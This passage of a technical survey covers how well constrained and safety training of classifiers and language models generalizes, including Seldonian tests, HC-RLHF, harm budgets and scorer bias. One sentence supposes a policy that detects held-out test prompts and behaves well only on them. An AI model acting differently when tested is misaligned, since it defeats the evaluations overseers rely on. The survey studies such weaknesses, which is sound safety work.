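| Learns only "pass" or "fail", and continues either way | about 1 million | 0.046 |
| Learns the exact held-out cost each time | about 10⁶⁸ | 0.14 |

Stopping at the first pass adds nothing to the count, because every earlier test must have failed. Exact scores increase the count much more, because each one can take 4,001 values. These margins cover the worst case, and a developer who isn't exploiting the scores will usually see a much smaller gap.

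The 2015 paper also proposes a *reusable holdout*, an algorithm that controls the analyst's access to the held-out data. As *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes it, the algorithm checks whether a result on the analyst's own data roughly matches the result on the held-out data. If they match, the analyst gets back only the result on their own data; otherwise, the answer reveals a noisy version of the held-out result. The number of overfitted candidates the algorithm can handle therefore grows only with the square of the size of the held-out set.

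### Correcting a trained model with four numbers

Separate data can also help to enforce a constraint. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, studied a fairness constraint called equalized odds. For a lender, it requires that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of approval in both of two groups, and likewise for people who would not repay. The method splits the data in half:

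1. On one half, choose the classifier with the lowest error among those that nearly satisfy the constraint.
2. On the other half, fit four probabilities of approval, one for each combination of a person's group and the classifier's prediction.

Let n be the total number of examples and P the probability of the rarest combination of group and outcome. With high probability, the remaining difference between the groups is at most a constant times

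√( ln(1/δ) / (nP) )

The VC dimension of the classifiers appears in the bound on the error rate but not in this one, because the second half of the data only has to determine four numbers.

Woodworth and colleagues also proved that the first step alone can do worse as the class grows. For some finite class Π and distribution, the difference after this step is at least 3·ln((|Π| − 1)/5)/(4nP) with probability at least one half. For a million classifiers and nP = 1,000, this is about 0.009. The lower bound shrinks like 1/n and the upper bound for the first step like 1/√n, so exactly how much a larger class can increase the difference remains an open question.

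The first step is still necessary. Suppose that half of all applicants repay, that a person's group predicts repayment correctly 95% of the time, and that their financial record predicts it correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. The most accurate classifier uses only the group. Any fair correction of that classifier has to treat everyone alike, so its error is 50%. A classifier that uses only the financial record is already fair and has an error of 10%.

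A chatbot can be corrected in a comparable way by adjusting a single number, the share of prompts it refuses at random. If its average cost on 4,000 held-out prompts is 0.12, its expected cost is at most 0.139. Refusing 29% of prompts at random then brings the expected cost below 0.10, if refusals have zero cost. This works for a model of any size, but few users would accept so many refusals.

### Setting the multipliers on separate data

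In *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) extended the idea to constraints in general. In ordinary dual ascent, the same data determine the model's parameters and the Lagrange multipliers. They instead fit the parameters on a training set and the multipliers on a separate validation set, much as developers use validation data to choose settings such as the learning rate.

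This version has one weight for the objective and one for each of the m constraints, and the weights sum to 1. In each round, an optimizer trains a model on the training set with the current weights. The algorithm then measures the model's costs on the validation set and shifts weight towards any constraint the model violates. The final classifier is a random mixture of models from different rounds.

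The validation set can influence the models only through the weights. Cotter and colleagues round the weights to a finite grid and assume that the optimizer always returns the same model for the same weights. The training set alone then determines the model at each grid point, so the union bound only has to cover those models, however many parameters each one has.

The size of the grid depends on the number of constraints, because each constraint adds a dimension. If no loss exceeds B in absolute value, a grid of at most (10B/ε)^m points is fine enough for an accuracy of ε. For constraint costs with a range of 1 and N validation examples, the gap between validation cost and expected cost is at most

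√( (m·ln(10B/ε) + ln(2m/δ)) / 2N )

With B = 1, ε = 0.01 and one constraint, the grid has at most 1,000 points, and 4,000 validation examples give a gap of 0.036, almost the same as for the best of 1,000 candidates. With ten constraints, the gap rises to 0.097.

The theorem limits the constraint violation to this gap plus ε/w, where w is the average weight on the objective. If the constraints are hard to satisfy, w can approach 0, so a small gap alone does not guarantee that the constraints hold. The theorem's lower bound on w and its bound on the loss both contain the generalization gap of the whole class on the training set, which is vacuous for a large network. But a developer can read the value of w directly after training.

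The algorithm would also take a great deal of compute for a language model. With one constraint, ε = 0.01 and validation costs between −1 and 1, the theorem requires about 55,000 rounds, each of which trains a model almost to its optimum. In their experiments, Cotter and colleagues instead update the parameters and weights together in small steps. The guarantee then no longer applies, as they acknowledge, because each model depends on the whole history of the weights and there is no longer one model per grid point.

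The experiments compared this simpler method with a baseline on four datasets, averaging over 100 random splits. The baseline used all the training data for both parameters and weights, while the simpler method used half for each. The table gives results on test data, where a negative violation means that the classifier met every constraint by a margin.

| Dataset | Error, one dataset | Error, two datasets | Largest violation, one dataset | Largest violation, two datasets |
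|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 17.3% | 19.9% | 0.022 | −0.008 |
| Business Entity Resolution | 22.2% | 22.1% | 0.073 | 0.072 |
| Adult | 15.6% | 16.9% | 0.011 | 0.005 |
| COMPAS | 35.3% | 37.8% | 0.038 | 0.004 |

On COMPAS, the baseline met its constraints by 0.005 in training but violated them by 0.038 on test data, a gap of 0.043. With two datasets, it met them by 0.003 in training and violated them by 0.004 on test data, a gap of 0.007. The error rate rose by 2.5 percentage points, as expected when only half the data is used to train the parameters.

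The method did not help on Business Entity Resolution, a Google dataset for deciding whether two descriptions refer to the same business. The problem has 19 constraints, 16 of them for individual countries, and the classifier still violated at least one by 0.040 on the validation data. In a separate experiment with simulated data, using two datasets helped most with the most complex network. This fits the theory, but the violations are averages over runs, so they do not show how often a single run met its constraints.

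### Returning a policy only if it passes

A stricter use of separate data is to withhold any policy that fails a test. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, call algorithms of this kind *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The usual design has three steps:

1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use one part to choose a single candidate that performs well and seems likely to pass the test.
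3. Use the other part to compute an upper bound on the candidate's expected cost. Return the candidate if the bound is within the threshold, and otherwise return "no solution found".

The probability that the algorithm returns a policy that violates the threshold must be at most δ. "No solution found" counts as safe, so an algorithm that always returned it would meet this requirement. The UMass web page *AI Safety* explains that this answer is necessary because a user may ask for something impossible or supply too little data.

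The guarantee limits the probability that an unsafe policy passes the test to at most δ. It does not mean that a policy which passes is safe with probability 1 − δ. Suppose that 100 developers each train a policy whose expected cost slightly exceeds the threshold and test it with δ = 0.05. On average, up to five of the policies pass, and all of those violate the constraint. The probability that a passing policy is safe also depends on how often training produces safe policies.

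Thomas and colleagues demonstrated the design on records of 43,303 Brazilian students, predicting their university grades from entrance exams. Three standard methods overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's, with a difference of about 0.3 grade points, according to UMass. The Seldonian versions kept the difference within 0.05 and always returned a solution.

Another experiment tested whether algorithms could improve insulin doses for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes without making low blood sugar more common. A standard algorithm often returned treatments that made it more common, even though its objective penalized low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm returned no such treatments in 200 trials, and it found better treatments with one to five months of data. For a given amount of data, zero failures in 200 trials rules out failure rates above about 1.5% with 95% confidence.

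Many of these algorithms are only *quasi-Seldonian*, meaning they rely on reasonable but false assumptions, such as that an average of finitely many costs is exactly normally distributed. Strict versions avoid such assumptions. When Thomas and colleagues trained classifiers on the student records under five definitions of fairness, both the strict and the quasi-Seldonian versions returned solutions with a reasonable amount of data.

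### High-Confidence Safe RLHF

Chittepu and colleagues applied this design to language models. Their method, High-Confidence Safe RLHF (HC-RLHF), trains a policy much as Safe RLHF does and then tests it on prompts kept out of training.

The training constraint is deliberately pessimistic. Safe RLHF requires the average cost to stay within the threshold, here written τ. HC-RLHF requires

average cost + K · (standard deviation of the cost) ≤ τ

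K, the number of standard deviations by which the average cost must be below the threshold, is a weighted sum of two terms. The first allows for the small batches used to estimate the cost during training, and the second for the finite number of prompts in the later test. Chittepu and colleagues chose weights of 4 and 2 by experiment. With 4,000 test prompts, δ = 0.1 and batches of 128 responses, K is about 0.50. The constraint is enforced with a Lagrange multiplier and running estimates of the mean and standard deviation.

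The test scores one response to each held-out prompt and computes an upper bound from Student's t-distribution:

U = average cost − τ + t · s / √N

Here s is the standard deviation of the held-out costs, and t is about 1.28 for δ = 0.1 and N = 4,000. If U is at most 0, the method returns the policy. The average therefore has to be only 0.02 standard deviations below the threshold, a small fraction of the margin that training aims for. (The published pseudocode leaves out the subtraction of τ, which matters unless τ = 0.)

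By the theorem, the probability that HC-RLHF returns a policy with an expected cost above τ is at most δ. This error occurs only if the true excess over τ is positive while U, the upper bound on that excess, is zero or negative. U must then be below the true excess, which happens with probability at most δ if the t-test is valid. The proof does not depend on the training method or the size of the model.

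The experiments used Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.2-3B. GPT-4o mini compared answers to 100 unseen prompts from Llama models trained with HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF. It rated the HC-RLHF answer more harmless in 46% of cases and the Safe RLHF answer more harmless in 29%. It rated the HC-RLHF answer more helpful in 55% of cases and the Safe RLHF answer more helpful in 30%. The results for Qwen2.5-3B were similar.

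To check the guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues ran 30 trials with Qwen2-1.5B, τ = 0, δ = 0.1 and training sets of 1,000 prompts. All 30 policies passed the test, and all met the threshold on a large separate dataset. Zero failures in 30 independent trials would exclude only failure rates above about 10%, which is just enough to check a guarantee of at most 10%. But the trials resampled prompts from the same data, so they were not fully independent.

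The test also never rejected a candidate, so the method would have had the same record without it. The trials are therefore evidence that pessimistic training produced safe candidates, but they don't show how often the test would pass an unsafe one. A more direct check would run the test on policies known to be slightly above the threshold and count how many pass.

Another experiment varied the threshold for Llama3.2-3B, using 72,000 prompts for training and 4,000 for the test. The table shows whether the trained policy met each threshold on a large separate dataset.

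| Threshold | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Met | Met | Met | Not met | Not met |
| HC-RLHF | Met | Met | Met | Met | Met |

This was a single trial, which Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge is not enough to establish a failure rate. HC-RLHF also aimed for a lower average cost than Safe RLHF at every threshold, so part of its advantage may come from the stricter target alone. Safe RLHF with an equally tightened threshold would be a fairer comparison. The results do not include costs measured in training, so it is unclear whether Safe RLHF met the −9 and −12 thresholds in training but failed to generalize, or never met them in training.

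### How much the test depends on its assumptions

The t-test is exact only if the costs are normally distributed. With 4,000 prompts, the average cost is usually close enough to normal for the test to work well, but the test can fail when harm is rare. Suppose that each cost is 0 or 1 and the policy's expected cost is 0.00025, which exceeds the threshold of 0.0002. With probability about 37%, none of the 4,000 answers is harmful. The sample mean and standard deviation are then both 0, so the t-test's upper limit on the expected cost is 0 and the policy passes. The test therefore wrongly passes this policy at least that often, although its error rate is supposed to be at most 10%.

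Chittepu and colleagues also give a version of the test based on Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't assume normality but requires bounded costs. It is much more conservative than the t-test. If scores lie between −20 and 20 with a standard deviation of 5, the t-test adds 0.10 to the average cost and Hoeffding's inequality adds 0.68. At a threshold of −4, the difference may not matter much. For costs of 0 or 1, the exact binomial calculation avoids both the normality assumption and the conservatism of Hoeffding's inequality.

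The cost model is a larger weakness, because both tests bound only the scores it gives. Chittepu and colleagues trained theirs on pairs of answers in which people had marked the more harmful one. The training loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it. Safe RLHF has extra loss terms that push the scores of harmful answers above 0 and those of harmless answers below 0, but HC-RLHF drops them. Its data therefore do not determine which score separates harmful from harmless answers, and a threshold of 0 or −12 has no fixed meaning in terms of harm. Human labels on the held-out answers would give the threshold a clear meaning, but the number of labels would then limit N. A biased cost model also causes errors that more held-out prompts cannot reduce.

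Like the earlier bounds, the guarantee covers only prompts from the distribution that produced the sample. In an extreme case, the held-out prompts differ in style from real ones, and a policy that recognizes the difference would pass the test by behaving well only on the held-out prompts.

### Certifying a model without explaining it

A held-out test certifies a single finished model but does not explain why training would produce a safe one. The bound holds whatever the reason for the low cost, so this hardly matters when deciding whether to deploy that model. A theorem about the whole class could in principle provide assurance before training, but at the size of a language model it does not distinguish a policy that generalizes from one that has memorized its prompts.

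The objection matters more for planning, because a developer cannot use a test to work out how many prompts to train on or how far to tighten the threshold. A result of "no solution found" also does not show what to change. The pessimistic constraint in HC-RLHF makes a pass more likely, but no theorem gives the probability of passing.

A certificate also stops applying whenever the developer updates the model. Suppose a developer releases a new version every week for a year and wants all 52 bounds to hold together with probability 95%. With 4,000 held-out prompts, the margin rises from 0.019 for a single version to 0.029. If the developer uses earlier scores to decide on later updates, keeping the 0.029 margin requires a fresh set of 4,000 prompts each week, or 208,000 in total.

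Developers can also test the training procedure itself by running it repeatedly on fresh data and counting how many of the resulting models violate the threshold. They need 59 runs without a violation to show with 95% confidence that the procedure produces a violating model at most 5% of the time. That many runs is feasible for a small model but usually takes far too much compute for a large one.

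## Experiments that compare training cost with cost on new prompts

The theorems give an upper bound on the generalization gap. Researchers can measure the gap itself by scoring a trained model on both its training data and new data. Many papers on constrained training report only the score on new data, which shows whether the model met its threshold there. If it didn't, readers can't tell whether the model also missed the threshold on its training data or met it there and failed to generalize.

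### Fairness and robustness in classifiers

Chamon and Ribeiro tested Lagrangian training on several classifiers. On Adult, a dataset for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, they trained a neural network with 64 hidden units. They constrained its predicted probabilities to stay nearly the same for each person when the recorded gender changed. Changing the gender flipped about 8% of test predictions without the constraint and about 0.1% with it.

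On COMPAS, they limited the average effect of 13 different changes to a defendant's gender, race or both. Before constrained training, changing gender alone flipped 21.4% of test predictions. Afterward it flipped none, and no other change flipped more than 0.02%. Accuracy fell from 69.4% to 67.9%.

A network can meet these constraints by giving gender and race almost no weight. This works on every input, so it is unsurprising that the result carried over to new people. The only similar shortcut for a harmfulness constraint is to refuse everything. Chamon and Ribeiro also constrained a divergence between predicted probabilities, but they reported flipped predictions instead of the divergence, and only for test data, so their results do not give a generalization gap.

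Their robustness experiments have the same limitation. They trained an image network on FMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and required an average loss of at most 0.4 on images that an attack had altered by up to 0.04 per pixel. An unconstrained network classified 93.5% of clean test images correctly and none of the attacked ones. The constrained network scored 88% on clean images and 85% under attack. These test results are accuracies rather than losses, and the test attack was stronger than the one used in training.

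When the attack could alter pixels by up to 0.08, the constrained network's accuracy dropped to 9%. More training images under the weaker attack would not have prevented this, because the threshold applied only to that attack. Training on attacks of random strength, averaging about 0.07, kept accuracy at 67% even for changes of 0.12.

### Why a binding constraint fails about half the time

A constraint is *binding* if loosening it would allow a better objective value. When a constraint is binding, the training cost ends at the threshold. Xue, Sun and Yurochkin (2023) prove in *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees* that, in this case, the chance of violating the true constraint approaches one half as the sample grows.

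If Ĵ(π) = c, the violation J(π) − c equals the generalization gap. For a model with a fixed number of parameters, the trained policy approaches π*, the best policy that meets the true constraint, as the sample grows. Its gap therefore approaches the gap of π*. Since π* does not depend on the sample, the central limit theorem implies that the gap of π* is roughly normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of the cost of π*, so this gap is positive about half the time.

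More data makes the violations smaller but not less frequent. If each prompt's cost is 0 or 1 and the mean cost is at the threshold of 0.10, the standard deviation of the cost per prompt is 0.3. With 10,000 training prompts, the gap between the training cost and the expected cost on new prompts then has a standard deviation of 0.003.

To succeed more often, training can use the stricter condition

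Ĵ(π) + z · σ̂/√N ≤ c

where σ̂ is the standard deviation of the policy's costs on the sample and z is a quantile of the normal distribution. For a success rate of 95%, z is 1.64, and the margin in the example is 0.005. Uniform convergence over a million policies needed a margin of 0.029 with the same number of prompts. The smaller margin covers only the ordinary fluctuations of one policy, and it is exact only in the limit of a large sample.

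This condition is awkward to optimize because the margin changes with the policy. Xue and colleagues replace it with one that dual ascent can handle, which requires the weighted average cost to stay within the threshold for every weighting of the training examples that is close enough to equal. The worst such weighting shifts weight towards costly examples and raises the average by about z · σ̂/√N, so the two conditions are nearly equivalent.

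Failure is much more likely when several constraints bind. If ten binding constraints are independent, ordinary training meets all of them on only about one sample in 1,000. Even if each holds with probability 95%, all ten hold only about 60% of the time.

To test the theory, Xue and colleagues treated the whole Adult dataset as the population, so they could compute the true value of every constraint. They then drew 100 random samples of half its size and trained a logistic regression on each. The constraint limited how much the share of people predicted to have a high income could differ between men and women, with limits ranging from one to five percentage points.

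Ordinary training met the true constraint about half the time. Xue and colleagues report that with the adjusted constraint, the success rates matched the targets of 60%, 75%, 90% and 95%, but they show these rates only as plots. With 100 samples, a measured rate near 95% has a standard error of about two points. Aiming for 95% raised the classification error by about two points. The two-dataset method of Cotter and colleagues was only slightly better than ordinary training at meeting the constraint.

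Xue and colleagues also varied the sample size in a simulated problem of choosing stock levels for four products. As the sample grew from 30 to 3,000, the success rates over 1,000 repetitions approached the predicted rates.

The proof assumes a single best solution and a smooth problem around it, which large networks do not have. It also assumes that choosing the policy on the same sample has a negligible effect. Each parameter ends up about 1/√N away from its ideal value, and the slope of the gap between expected and training cost in that parameter is also about 1/√N, so each parameter adds a term of order 1/N. These terms usually make the expected cost higher than the training cost, because training favors settings whose cost happens to be low on the sample. With d parameters they add up to roughly d/N, compared with σ/√N for the ordinary fluctuations. This effect is harmless for four stock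 levels, but a large network whose training cost sits exactly at the threshold could violate the constraint much more than half the time.

### A harm budget for a vision-language model

Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, applied two expected-cost constraints, which Han calls *budgets*, to Qwen3-VL-2B, a two-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. One limited the average harm score on harmful requests to 10%, and the other limited the average refusal score on benign requests to 10%.

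The training set had 120 harmful and 200 benign prompts. Han trained a LoRA adapter with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Training ran for 80 steps with eight prompts per step, or about two passes over the data. A frozen language model with four billion parameters supplied the scores, after a correction described below. A separate, larger model judged the results.

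| Prompts | Original model | Trained without a budget | Trained with the 10% budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training prompts, last 20 steps | Not given | Not given | 3.2% (one run) |
| 1,037 held-out adversarial prompts | 17.1% | 8.9% | 4.8% |
| HADES, an unseen benchmark | 48.4% | 28.9% | 12.8% |

The figures for the two trained models on new prompts are averages over three runs. The model stayed within its 10% harm budget on the held-out prompts but exceeded it on HADES, which hides harmful intent in specially optimized images.

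The increase from 3.2% to 4.8% could easily be sampling error. If training drew harmful and benign prompts in proportion to their numbers, the 3.2% is based on about 240 responses to 60 harmful prompts, so its standard error is at least 1.1 points. The increase also comes from a single run. In addition, training sampled responses at random, whereas the held-out test always took the most likely token.

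The two sets of prompts also differ. Han selected training prompts on which the original model gave both harmful and harmless answers in four tries, so at least a quarter of those answers were harmful. Constrained training cut that share to 3.2%, a reduction of at least 87%, compared with 72% on the held-out prompts. The easier held-out prompts may therefore hide a real generalization gap. However, selecting prompts based on only four answers each overstates how harmful the original model was on the training prompts.

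On HADES, most of the increase comes from the change in prompts. Safety training reduced harmfulness by 74% relative to the original model, about the same as on the held-out set, but the original model was almost three times as harmful on HADES. Safety training can therefore achieve the same relative reduction on new prompts and still miss an absolute threshold.

The harm budget was not binding at the end of the run with the 3.2% rate. Han reports that the corrected score stayed within three points of the labeled rate, so the score was at most 6.2%, well under the budget. At that level, the update rule was still lowering the multiplier by 0.02 to 0.05 per step. Longer training might have let harm rise towards 10%, which would have been a harder test of generalization.

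Han also varied the harm budget, in single runs with a different scorer called Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for yes-or-no questions.

| Harm budget | Harm score at the end of training | Judged harm on held-out prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 12.2% |
| 20% | 15% | 12.0% |
| 10% | 12% | 7.6% |
| 5% | 9% | 6.5% |

The run with a 5% budget ended with 6.5% harm on held-out prompts, but this is not a failure to generalize, because the training score was still 9% and the multiplier was still rising when training stopped. Han reports that a longer run of 120 steps settled. In every row, harm was lower on held-out prompts than in training, probably because Han had chosen difficult training prompts. The difference would be even larger if both columns used judged harm, because Jev understated harm by about three points on labeled training responses.

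### When the multiplier has no effect

Standard GRPO can also stop a constraint from working during training. On a harmful prompt, Han's reward is 1 − (1 + λ)p, where p is the harm score and λ is the multiplier. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Both the difference and the standard deviation contain the factor 1 + λ, so it cancels, and raising λ does not change the update.

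In three runs with this method, the multiplier rose to between 3.2 and 4.7 while the harm score stayed between 15% and 21%. Held-out harm was 10.2%, compared with 8.9% without a budget. If a paper reported only the held-out figure, this would look like a small generalization failure, even though the model was far over its budget in training.

For the main results, Han used a remedy that Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*. It standardizes the reward and each cost separately before combining them using the multipliers, so a larger multiplier does put more weight on its constraint.

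### How a biased scorer shifts the threshold

A multiplier responds to the average score, so a scorer that is wrong on average changes the constraint. Let h be the true harm rate under some reference labels, and let b be the scorer's bias, meaning its average score minus h. If the multiplier settles between zero and its maximum, the average score must equal the budget ε. Since the average score is h + b,

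h = ε − b

With a 10% budget, a scorer that overstates harm by four points limits actual harm to 6%, and one that understates it by four points allows 14%. If the effective budget ε − b is lower than any rate the policy can reach, the multiplier rises to its maximum. If ε − b is above the rate the policy would have without the constraint, the multiplier falls to zero and the constraint has no effect.

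Han encountered this problem with the refusal budget. The uncorrected scorer gave benign training responses an average refusal score of 18%, when only 2% were refusals. With this 16-point bias, meeting the 10% budget would have required a true refusal rate of −6%, which is impossible. The multiplier on refusals therefore kept rising, and the resulting pressure against refusing nearly canceled the effect of the harm budget. Harm on held-out prompts was 7.6%, compared with 4.8% after the scorer was corrected.

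To correct the bias, Han labeled training responses and fitted a curve that converts scores into rates without reversing their order. About 200 labels per question reduced the bias to around one point. Han used the corrected scores only in the penalty and the multiplier update. The basic reward still used the original scores, because the curve has flat steps that would give different responses the same score.

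Han also tested the effect of bias separately from the ability to rank responses, by raising Jev's scores to the power 0.3 or 3. This leaves their order unchanged but turns a score of 0.5 into 0.81 or 0.125. With the inflated scores, both multipliers rose to their maximum of 10 in all three runs. With the deflated scores, the harm multiplier returned to zero every time, and held-out harm was 12.2%, compared with 7.5% for the unmodified scores and no better than without a budget. A scorer that ranks responses well can therefore still cause training to enforce the wrong threshold.

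A held-out test with the same scorer does not detect this bias, and the bias can change during training. Han's open scorer understated harm by 24 points early in training but by two points on average over the whole run, so the labels had to come from many stages of training.

The reference labels also contain errors. For one model trained with corrected scores, the main judge, which uses only text, estimated held-out harm at 7.1%. A second judge that also uses the images estimated it at 12.6%, which is over the budget. An estimate based on a human annotator's labels for 200 responses was 8.2%. The choice of judge changed the result by 5.5 points, while the standard error from testing about 1,000 prompts was about 0.8 points.

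### Larger gaps in mathematics

Girgis and colleagues provide clearer evidence of a gap. They trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, to give short answers while keeping the share of correct answers above a threshold. If a wrong answer has a cost of 1, this is an expected-cost constraint. They report that their method met every threshold on the training set, as did PPO-Lagrangian, an older method that trains a second network to predict rewards and costs.

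| Model size | Wrong answers allowed | Wrong on test data, Constrained GRPO | Wrong on test data, PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 25% | 28.8% | 39.6% |
| 3 billion | 10% | 19.8% | 35.8% |
| 7 billion | 5% | 11.3% | 10.9% |

Girgis and colleagues call this "a small shift", but the two larger models trained with Constrained GRPO made about twice as many mistakes as their thresholds allowed. They do not give the training error rates, so the gaps could be larger than the differences in the table.

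Ordinary sampling error cannot explain gaps this large. GSM8K has 7,473 training problems, so for a policy fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality would limit the gap to 1.4 points with 95% probability. Xue and colleagues' calculation gives a standard deviation of about 0.35 points for an error rate of 10%. The three-billion-parameter model's test result is 9.8 points over the threshold, while its standard error on 1,319 test problems is only 1.1 points.

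The models made four passes over the training problems, so they may have learned some of the answers. Part of the gap may also predate the constrained training, if the original models had already seen these problems. In either case, the bound for a fixed policy does not apply.

Memorization is a less convincing explanation for some of the PPO-Lagrangian results. The three-billion-parameter model broke the required format in 24.1% of its test answers, although the threshold was 1%. Following a format hardly depends on which problem the model is solving, so training and testing may have differed in some other way, such as how the model sampled its answers. The format constraint generalized much better under Constrained GRPO, with a model of the same size breaking the format in 1.3% of its answers.

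Girgis and colleagues also trained a model to plan routes for a car. Separate constraints limited the share of plans that caused a collision, left the drivable area or went in the wrong direction to 1% each. In the first stage of testing, the rates were 4.3%, 7.2% and 1.1%. In the second stage, which uses synthetic scenes that start from a disturbed position, they were 14.7%, 17.0% and 10.3%. The test scenes were deliberately harder than the training scenes. At one point in training, collisions also became more common as the model learned to stay in the drivable area. The test rates alone therefore do not show how much of the violation comes from sampling error.

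### Average constraints and the worst cases

Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, fine-tuned small language models with a separate constraint for each training example. They write that the distribution of violations generalizes to new data, but their main results give only test values. These results do show how much violations can vary around their average.

In one task, a model ranked text passages by relevance, and a relevant passage had to score higher than the irrelevant ones by a set amount. A constraint value above 0 is a violation. In the worst 5% of test cases, the value averaged 120 for a model trained with an average constraint and 2.4 for a model trained with individual constraints. Tightening the average constraint did not remove the largest violations.

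The difference was smaller but still clear for safety, where the model had to assign a high probability to refusing harmful requests. The corresponding figures were 0.31 and 0.09. The model with individual constraints refused all the held-out harmful requests, and its win rate on ordinary instructions fell by 5%. Models trained with average constraints reached the same refusal rate with a 9% drop in win rate.

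### Variation between runs, sample sizes and models

A small gap in one run does not guarantee a small gap in the next. With Jev's unmodified scores and a 10% harm budget, Han's three runs ended with held-out harm of 7.6%, 5.1% and 9.8%. All three met the budget on these prompts, but even if the runs were fully independent, three successes would rule out only failure rates above 63% with 95% confidence. For one average constraint, Hounie and colleagues report much more variation, with 78% of responses harmless, plus or minus 30 points.

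There is little evidence on how the gap depends on the number of prompts. Han used the same 120 harmful prompts throughout, and Girgis and colleagues did not vary the number of mathematics problems. Xue and colleagues varied the sample size in their simulation, but the simulation had only four parameters to choose.

Evidence on model size is also hard to interpret. In the GSM8K results for Constrained GRPO, the excess over the threshold was 3.8 points for the smallest model, 9.8 for the middle one and 6.3 for the largest. But each model had a different threshold, and the smallest also had a higher learning rate. Han tried an eight-billion-parameter model, but it already met the harm budget, so the corrected constraint stayed inactive. Elenter and colleagues varied model capacity, but they measured oscillations during training instead of the generalization gap.

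A more informative experiment would train the same model on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 prompts from one source, with several runs at each size and a threshold strict enough to bind. The researchers would then score each trained model on its training prompts and on new prompts from the same source, using the same scorer and sampling settings. Repeating this with models of different sizes under the same threshold would show whether the gap between the two scores grows with model size.
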